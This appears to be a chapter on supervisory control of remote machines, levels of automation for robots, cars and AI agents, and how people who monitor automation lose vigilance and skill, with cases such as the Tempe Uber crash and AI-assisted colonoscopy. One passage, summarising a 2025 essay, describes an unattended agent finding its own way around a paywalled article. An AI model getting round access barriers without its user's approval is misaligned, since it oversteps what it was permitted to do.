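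The designer or operator has to choose the constant b, which involves a trade-off. A larger b transmits contact forces more strongly but makes the arm feel heavier in free movement. Ideally, the operator would lower b while moving through open space and raise it just before touching something. Other methods track the energy that enters and leaves, and add damping or limit force only when the energy balance makes it necessary.

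None of these methods makes the force arrive sooner, so an operator with a 3.5-second delay still learns of a collision 3.5 seconds after the hand movement that caused it. Sheridan concluded in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that delayed force should not be fed back continuously to the controlling hand, because it disturbs a movement that the operator could otherwise manage by moving and waiting. He suggested passing on only sudden or large forces, and only briefly, while the system ignores the hand's movements. Black thought showing the force as a simple picture on the screen might be enough.

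Two German space experiments show how much delay matters. ROTEX, a robot arm that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds, and its engineers left force feedback out of the control loop. ROKVISS, on the International Space Station from 2004, used a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its operators on the ground could feel what the arm touched.

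### Predictive displays

If the picture from a distant machine arrives too late, a local computer can predict it and draw it for the operator. This predictive display sends each command both to the machine and to a local model of it. The model responds at once, so the operator can steer it continuously, and the real machine makes the same movements later.

Haugo describes an early test by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, in which people drove a simulated lunar rover along a ridge using a picture that changed only once every 8 seconds. They had to go extremely slowly to keep control, and needed about six minutes. When a small square on the screen continuously showed the rover's predicted current position, they finished in almost half the time. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed the same aid for submersibles that send back slow video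 or sonar. He reported good control in simulations where it was otherwise "practically impossible".

Mark Noyes, a student of Sheridan's, extended the idea to arms in 1982. His computer drew a stick figure of the arm over the delayed video, showing where the real arm would reach. If the operator stopped for one round trip, the arm in the video lined up with the figure. According to Sheridan, operators could be more confident of each move before stopping to check it, which saved several waits. In the six-wait example, cutting the waits to two would reduce the time from 27 seconds to about 12.

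The prediction's accuracy depends on the model's. Noyes's figure could show where the gripper would be but not whether the block had slipped out of it. The ROTEX engineers modelled the surrounding objects as well as the arm and used sensor readings from the Shuttle to correct the model. That worked in a small, well-measured work cell, but engineers have much less information for modelling rubble or an unmapped seabed.

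### Why engineers moved decisions to the far end

A predictive display can reduce the number of waits, but each remaining wait still lasts a full round trip. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) accepted Ferrell's finding that delay does not make remote work impossible, but pointed out that a complex job over a long delay may take intolerably long. With a 20-minute round trip to Mars, the six-wait task would take two hours.

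Some events are also over before the operator receives any picture of them. An object that slips from a gripper half a metre above the floor lands in about a third of a second. Sheridan notes that a distant operator can be too slow to prevent a collision or a dropped object even when the link adds no delay. A controller at the far end, with its own sensors, has to react instead. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) includes a modest version among its options, an arm that automatically switches to a yielding kind of control when it touches something.

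The division of labour follows from the nested loops of Sperry's autopilot. A fast loop on the remote machine holds the grip and stops at contact, while a person runs a slower loop around it over the delayed link. The person waits out the delay once per instruction rather than once per small movement, and each instruction can cover more as the machine becomes more capable. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed this arrangement in 1967 and called it supervisory control. NASA runs its Mars rovers this way, and self-driving car companies use a similar division when remote staff advise a car that steers itself.

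McCandlish tried it on a simulated gripper that had to put a block into a hole. The operator could steer directly or call up one of three routines for the parts that needed the most care: grasping and lifting the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. The routines relied on simulated touch and load sensors in the gripper. They reduced the need for close watching more than they saved time, and operators needed more training to use them than to steer by hand. Operators also tended to want the picture while a routine was running, to check that it was doing what they intended.

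## Supervisory control and levels of automation

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed supervisory control as a compromise between direct steering and full autonomy. Direct steering made the operator wait after every small move, and nobody could yet build a robot that could handle any situation on its own.

Their design puts a computer at each end of the link. The remote computer pursues a short-range goal by itself, such as moving the gripper forward until it touches something. The operator chooses these goals, adjusts how the remote machine behaves, and can still guide the arm directly if necessary. The computer on the operator's side translates commands into a form the remote computer can use. It can also simulate the remote machine, so the operator sees at once what a command is likely to do.

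A signal takes at least 188 seconds to travel to Mars and back. Commanding ten small moves one at a time therefore means at least 31 minutes of waiting, while a single command that covers all ten means about three.

The operator's goals also make the computer's planning easier. Suppose a gripper has to move block A across a grid of 100 squares, and block B is in the way. A person can see this in a moment, but a computer in 1967 could detect it only by brute-force search. The gripper can be open or closed on any square, and each block can be on any square, so the computer has to search 200 × 100 × 100 = 2 million arrangements. If the operator tells it to move B aside first and then move A, it has to search only 200 × 100 = 20,000 arrangements for each move.

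Ferrell and Sheridan expected the best division of work between supervisor and machine to depend on the delay. With a short delay, direct control is quickest. As the delay grows, the quickest arrangement leaves more of the decisions to the machine, but never all of them, because the machine would then need to be as versatile as its supervisor. They sketched this as curves but had no measurements to fit.

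### The supervisor's five jobs

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop, divide the supervisor's work into five jobs:

- Plan: decide what the computer should do and when it should stop.
- Teach: turn the plan into instructions the computer can follow.
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments, such as changing a setpoint.
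- Intervene: break into the automatic loop to end a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
- Learn: use the experience to plan better next time.

These jobs form nested loops. Monitoring and adjusting is the fastest loop. The loop from intervening back to giving new instructions is slower, and the loop from learning back to planning is the slowest.

In the strict sense, supervisory control requires a computer that closes a loop through the environment and so can respond to new information without further instructions. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a broader sense, in which the computer only turns a brief command into detailed actions or summarizes large amounts of data for display. The two can look the same to the supervisor, who sees everything through the computer, but a computer that only expands commands will keep executing them even when something unexpected happens.

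The division of work can also change with the state of the plant. In the nuclear power stations of the time, automatic equipment started the emergency cooling in an extreme event, and the operators had to take the follow-up actions. The operators handled less threatening faults entirely by themselves.

An earlier version of the list, in a 1979 report by Thurston Brooks and Sheridan, ended with trust instead of learning. Trust matters, according to the workshop report, because a supervisor who doubts the automation spends time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point prefers to do the job by hand. The supervisor's behaviour depends on how reliable the automation seems, which may differ from its actual reliability.

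### Unscrewing a nut with SUPERMAN

Brooks built a working supervisory system, SUPERMAN, for his master's thesis at MIT, with undersea work in mind. Human divers were on average about four times as fast as remote arms, so a remote vehicle could cost less per hour than a diver but more per job.

A computer can replay a recorded movement only if the object is where it was during the recording. A tool rack bolted to the vehicle always is, but a nut on a sunken pipe could be anywhere. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Superman*, solved this by letting the operator show the computer where the nut was. The operator taught the routine once, on any nut, by moving the arm through it and pressing buttons to record positions and add tests. To use it on another nut:

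1. The operator steers the hand onto the nut, lines it up and presses a button.
2. The computer takes the hand's position as the starting point and shifts and rotates the recorded movements to match.
3. The hand grips the nut and makes half a turn.
4. The hand pulls back while the computer measures the resistance. If the resistance is above a set level, the nut is still on its thread, so the hand lets go, turns back and repeats step 3.
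5. If the resistance is low, the nut is free. The hand drops it in a box fixed to the vehicle and returns to where the operator left it.
6. The computer gives control back to the operator.

The operator does the part that varies from nut to nut, and the computer does the rest. Step 4 is a feedback loop without a person in it. While it runs, the operator can watch through a camera and take over by pulling on the hand controller.

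A similar routine for putting a bolt in could recognise three outcomes. If the bolt became hard to turn during the first rotation, it was cross-threaded. If the hand could pull back freely after that rotation, the thread had not caught. Otherwise the computer kept turning the bolt until it reached a set tightness.

### What the experiment found

Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. In two, the operator controlled the arm's velocity with switches or a joystick. In the other two, the arm copied the position of a hand controller, with or without force feedback. The conditions favored manual control, since the link had no delay and the picture was clear.

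They divided the time for a supervised task into two parts:

T = t_s + t_c

Here t_s is the time the person takes to set up the task, and t_c is the time the computer takes to carry it out. Only t_s depends on the kind of manual control, because the person still has to steer the hand to the nut during set-up.

| Task | What the person sets up | Manual control that supervisory control failed to beat |
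|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Nothing but a button press | Position control with force feedback |
| Return the tool | Nothing but a button press | Position control with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Hand on the nut | Position control with force feedback |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Hand on each block | Position control, with or without force feedback |
| Open or close a valve | Hand on the valve | None with one camera view; the simpler modes with two |
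| Fill a bucket with a shovel | Shovel in position | Position control, with or without force feedback |

Brooks and Sheridan conclude in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that supervisory control improved on every manual mode except force-reflecting control, which was slightly faster but more prone to error. The table shows that the result varied by task. Supervisory control helped most with the tool rack, where the person had nothing to set up, and it helped untrained people more than trained ones. It also introduced a new error in block sorting, where people sometimes pressed the wrong button and the computer took the block to the wrong bucket.

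The evidence is limited in places. Three people did each of the first four tasks, and Brooks, who had over 200 hours of practice, was the only subject for the valve and the shovel. He and Sheridan did no significance tests. They calculated the supervised times for the nut and the valve by adding the computer's fixed time to the time people had taken to reach the object under manual control. This assumes that people place the hand as quickly when the computer will do the rest of the task as when they will do it themselves.

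In principle, a computer could copy the operator's best movement and never be slower than the operator. SUPERMAN lost time converting positions and checking forces, and it followed rigid paths, whereas a skilled person blended one movement into the next. A faster computer would remove much of that disadvantage.

The times also exclude the time spent teaching the routine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had suggested that supervisory control would save time above a certain level of task complexity, even counting the time for programming. The experiment neither confirmed nor refuted this. Any saving also depends on how often the routine is repeated. If a routine takes 10 minutes to teach and saves 20 seconds per nut, the operator recovers the teaching time after 30 nuts.

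Brooks and Sheridan noticed afterwards that people had needed rests between manual runs because of fatigue and boredom, but had done the supervised runs back to back without complaint. They had not planned to test this, but it agrees with McCandlish's simulation, where automatic routines also eased the work more than they saved time. Ferrell and Sheridan add that operators in that simulation did worse on the part of the task that remained manual.

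Delay should increase the advantage of supervisory control, because the computer can check each half-turn of the nut locally. SUPERMAN's builders did not get as far as testing this. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, tested their own system and found an advantage for supervisory control both without a delay and with a 3-second delay.

### How many machines one person can supervise

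While one machine works by itself, its supervisor can attend to another. Robotics researchers estimate the limit from two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a machine can go on working acceptably without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person then needs to get it ready to be left again. The number of machines that one person can supervise is the fan-out:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 90/15 + 1 = 7. During the 90 seconds, the person can give 15 seconds to each of six other robots and return to the first just as it needs help.

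Real numbers are lower because robots rarely need help in such a convenient order. Suppose that both times keep the same averages but follow exponential distributions, a common assumption in queueing theory. With seven robots, a robot that needs help waits an average of 24 seconds for it, and about 4.9 robots are working at any moment instead of six. With five robots, the average wait is 12 seconds and about 3.8 are working, so the last two robots together add the work of only about one.

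The person also has to recall what each robot was doing. If this takes 5 seconds, the interaction time is really 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to 5.5, so one person can supervise five robots. A supervisor working at the calculated limit has no spare time to deal with a breakdown. If one robot needs two minutes of attention, all the others will reach the end of their 90 seconds and stop or go wrong.

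Designers can raise the fan-out by lengthening the neglect time, usually by letting the machine make more decisions on its own. They then need a way to describe how much the machine decides.

### From Fitts's list to ten levels

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the list was meant to help designers decide whether a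 person or a machine should perform each function.

Such a list goes out of date as machines improve. Computers now search a large store of facts far better than people do, and they recognise many kinds of pattern at least as well. The list also assigns each function entirely to the person or the machine, so it cannot describe a computer that suggests an action and waits for an answer.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report filled that gap with a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the person did the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. Later publications often word the levels slightly differently, roughly as follows.

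| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
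| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Up to level 5, the person is in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act without their approval. At level 6, the person is on the loop, meaning that the system acts unless they veto the action in time. Levels 7 and above differ mainly in what the person is told after the system has acted.

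A system's actual level of automation can differ from its nominal one. If a level 6 system gives a person 5 seconds to veto an action, but the person needs 10 seconds to notice and understand the message, the system is in practice at level 7.

The ladder mainly describes decisions, but a machine can also help with the work before and after them. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, tracks nearby aircraft and predicts their paths automatically. It then recommends a climb or a descent, which the pilot carries out in most aircraft. The first two stages are almost fully automatic, the third is at about level 4, and the last is manual.

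This describes the system better than a single number could, but it means designers can't always say which of two systems is more automated. For example, one system might analyse everything and leave the action to the person, while another shows raw data and carries out the person's choice automatically.

### Levels for cars and AI agents

The best-known scale today is the one for driving from the standards body SAE International, which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also uses.

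| Level | Name | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drive, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drive, while the car controls either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Watch the road all the time, while the car controls both |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Be ready to take over when the car asks |
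| 4 | High Driving Automation | Nothing, within the conditions the car is designed for |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

The person's job changes most in the middle of the scale. At Level 2, the driver must monitor the car at all times. At Level 3, they can look away but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, if something goes wrong and nobody responds, the car must reach a fallback state by itself, such as stopping at the roadside.

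A 2025 essay, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, builds its scale around the user's role instead of the machine's abilities.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and works; the agent helps when called on | Accept or ignore each suggestion |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the agent's work or take over any part |
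| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | Comment, pause the work and request changes |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve, refuse or supply something missing, such as a password |
| Observer | The agent works alone throughout | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The essay follows one agent, with the same model and tools, as it researches a report at each level. When the user is a collaborator, the agent tells them about a paywalled article and they decide whether to get it or skip it. When the user is an approver, the agent asks for a password if it finds a login screen and otherwise ignores articles it cannot open. When the user is only an observer, the agent finds a way around the obstacle by itself.

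The example supports the essay's main claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can have a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

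On this basis the essay proposes autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or surroundings.

The proposed test starts with the agent working alone and adds help from a user, one role at a time, until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. This partly undoes the separation of autonomy from capability, because an agent designed to work alone will fail the first round if it is not good enough at the task.

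Neighbouring levels can also carry almost the same risk. The essay gives the example of one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a single click of approval to do so. A safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, even though any user could immediately give the approval.

### Whether levels help designers

Critics object that levels of automation describe the machine, when the difficult part of the design is the joint work between people and machines. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) argues that the levels of driving automation are named only for what the automation can do, treat that ability as fixed, and leave out the teamwork and interdependence on which the result depends.

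The person and the computer in SUPERMAN are interdependent. The computer can unscrew a nut only if the person has lined up the hand properly, and the person can't safely move on to the next bolt unless the computer reports any cross-threading on the last one. A levels-of-automation scale would put the positioning at level 1 and the unscrewing at about level 7, but these ratings don't capture how each task depends on the other.

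Another objection is that levels treat work as a fixed quantity to divide between people and machines. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automation changes the work itself. When Brooks automated the unscrewing, the operator now had to teach the routine, watch it and choose the right button. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they focused attention on the machine rather than on its collaboration with people.

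The critics want designers to start from the dependencies between person and machine. For each step, the designer asks what the person needs to know about the machine, what the machine needs from the person, and how either can help if the other gets stuck. One version is mixed-initiative interaction, in which either side can start an action and the two negotiate who does what.

Defenders reply that the levels were never meant to be a complete design method. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did supply a procedure with their four stages. The designer picks a level for each stage and asks how it will affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be, and revises the levels until the answers are acceptable.

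Wickens and the engineer Mica Endsley both defended the levels-of-automation approach in 2018. Whatever the method, someone still has to choose which decisions the machine makes, and a shared vocabulary lets researchers compare systems and predict their effects. Experiments such as Kaber and Endsley's, which varied the level of automation and then made the automation fail, would be hard to describe without that vocabulary.

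The defence of levels is strongest for research and regulation. A law can state that a driver may look away at Level 3 but not at Level 2, which would be hard to do with a list of dependencies. For design, the critics are right that the level leaves out much of what determines whether a person can do the job. Level 3 does not specify how many seconds the driver gets to take over. An approver who receives three requests a day has the same role on the agent scale as one who receives three a minute, but only the first has time to look into each request.

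## What happens to people who monitor automation

When automation works well, its supervisor spends most of a shift watching without intervening. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this makes people worse at their job, which is to take over when the automation fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over if it goes wrong.

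Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing around the target. The finer skills of gain and timing fade particularly quickly, so an expert who has only watched for a year may perform like a beginner and set the plant oscillating when it is already in trouble.

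Operators' knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have that experience.

Even an operator with fresh skills needs a picture of what the process is doing and what it is about to do. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without it.

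It is hard to watch closely when almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also make decisions faster and weigh more factors than a person can follow. The operator then can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

When a person has to take over, something out of the ordinary has usually gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but has less skill and a heavier workload. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

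Scattered studies supported this argument, which combines several mechanisms that experimenters have since examined separately. A person may miss a signal while watching for it, stop checking because the machine seems reliable, or notice the failure but no longer understand the system well enough to fix it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Lapses of vigilance

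During the Second World War, British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more radar echoes as their flights went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his two-hour clock test, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to report it.

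Accuracy dropped by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council report on tank crews. Experiments with many other tasks have found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

A person who misses more signals may be seeing less well, or may see just as well but want more certainty before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates these by also counting false alarms. Sensitivity is

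d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals the person reports, F is the share of non-signals they wrongly report, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that someone begins a watch with H at 80% and F at 5%. Then d′ = 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.48. An hour later H is 70% and F is 2.5%, so d′ = 0.52 + 1.96 = 2.48. The person is missing half as many signals again but can tell signals from non-signals as well as before. They have only become more reluctant to say yes.

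In many vigilance experiments, people become less willing over time to report a doubtful signal, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are. Their sensitivity to signals falls mainly in very demanding tasks, for example when events come quickly and the signal is hard to tell from its background.

How much people's attention declines during monitoring depends on the task. In several experiments people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout. In another experiment, with only three displays, performance fell from the first signal onwards. Even after a 10% drop, people still detect most signals, so Bainbridge went too far in citing Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

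### Trust that exceeds reliability

Mackworth's volunteers watched the clock without help, whereas a supervisor of automation shares the monitoring with a machine and has to decide how often to check the machine. Researchers call it complacency when the supervisor checks less often than the machine's reliability justifies.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions and sometimes missed one. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between these two rates every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant rate were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions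 the routine had missed.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they could see the failures, but in the busier version their attention was on steering and fuel. That was partly sensible, since those tasks couldn't be left alone and the gauges usually could. The effect didn't appear in a simulated air traffic control task from the late 1980s, where people with a computer aid were no worse at spotting the conflicts the aid missed than people who had no aid.

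Automation bias is a related problem, in which people use a machine's output instead of looking for themselves. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated mission with accurate gauges. Some also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

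Experience only partly protects people from being misled by automation. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and 45% for the most experienced.

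### Losing track of the system

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Automation can weaken it by hiding a fault, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel further and further to one side. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

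The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only watch automation, which makes them slow or wrong when they have to act. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested for it in 1995 with a navigation task in which help from an expert system ranged from none to full automation. When the expert system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions unaided. They had perceived the basic facts as well as the other participants did but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from working out decisions to passively receiving them.

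David Kaber and Endsley then varied how work was divided between person and computer in more detail, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). Thirty students had to eliminate boxes moving towards the centre of a screen before the boxes reached it. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Ten levels of automation divided the work of monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out between the student and the computer. In two of the four 10-minute trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students about the state of the task.

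Students handled the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. But some of this advantage depended on the automation working. After a failure, students recovered more slowly if they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were concentrating on future tasks and so ignored what was happening at the time.

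*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that students understood the state of the task better, and had a lower workload, when the computer made or shared the choice of strategy, including under full automation. The awareness result goes against the simple version of the out-of-the-loop problem. Plausibly, the boxes kept students so busy that relieving them of decisions gave them more time to look. The failures were also frequent and expected, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has gone months without one.

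In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse after a failure. These harms were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator, so it may be weaker for professionals doing realistic work.

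Even where the trade-off is real, automation can still be worthwhile. Suppose that automating a task cuts routine errors from 10 to 4 per 1,000 tasks, and that the automation fails once in 1,000 tasks. If the person's chance of mishandling that failure rises from 10% to 60%, automation prevents 6 routine errors for every 0.5 extra errors at failure, so it is worthwhile unless an error at failure does more than 12 times as much harm as a routine one. An error could easily be that harmful in an aircraft, though it might not be in a warehouse.

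### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response so that false alarms would not cause hard braking. Uber also disabled the car manufacturer's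 emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Even the trained operators in McRuer and Krendel's tracking experiments, who were expecting the target to move, took about that long to respond, and a car needs much longer to stop. The alert therefore came too late to be useful, and only an operator who was already watching the road could have helped. The car covered more than 100 metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

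Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named this failure to monitor as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little to address their complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

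Watching a phone fits complacency better than it fits the lapses in Mackworth's experiments, where people missed the jump while looking at the clock. Vasquez had driven the same route dozens of times, and an operator whose car handles a road night after night has little reason to think that the next glance away will matter. But a single crash can't show how much of the inattention came from the automation, since people also use phones while driving ordinary cars.

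### Skill loss among people who work with AI

Bainbridge's claim that skills fade is harder to test than her claims about attention, because it concerns changes over months and years. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually removed the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. These results support Bainbridge's claim more strongly for knowledge than for manual control.

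People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. In a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 software developers used an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% and the others 67%.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the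 AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations done without it in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients may have been different and the endoscopists busier. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination or how long the endoscopists had spent looking.

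The examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, although AI normally raises the rate. A change in the patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. So could a less thorough search, if the AI only partly made up for it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

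If AI did cause the fall, it probably wasn't because the endoscopists forgot their skills. They had an average of more than 27 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill they were still using. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the endoscopists less motivated and less focused when it was off, which would be closer to complacency carried over into unassisted work. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a polyp detector was running.

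*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that compared 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
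|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's detection rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone.

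The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced endoscopists, the lower end of the confidence interval puts the odds of finding a polyp afterwards at 0.76 times the earlier odds, which would be a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence for lasting skill loss in medicine is therefore weak so far, but a hospital that alternates between AI and unassisted work has reason to track its unassisted results.

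### Testing the remedies

One remedy for lost practice is to give people some of the work back. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version of this in 1996. Partway through a flight simulation, they returned the automated monitoring task to some participants for 10 minutes. Afterwards, they caught more of the automation's failures than participants whose task had stayed automated throughout.

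After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more manual practice than a short period per shift would give, yet their unassisted detection rate fell. If the AI caused the fall, regular practice did not prevent it. Simulators can reproduce only the faults that someone has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that simulator training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

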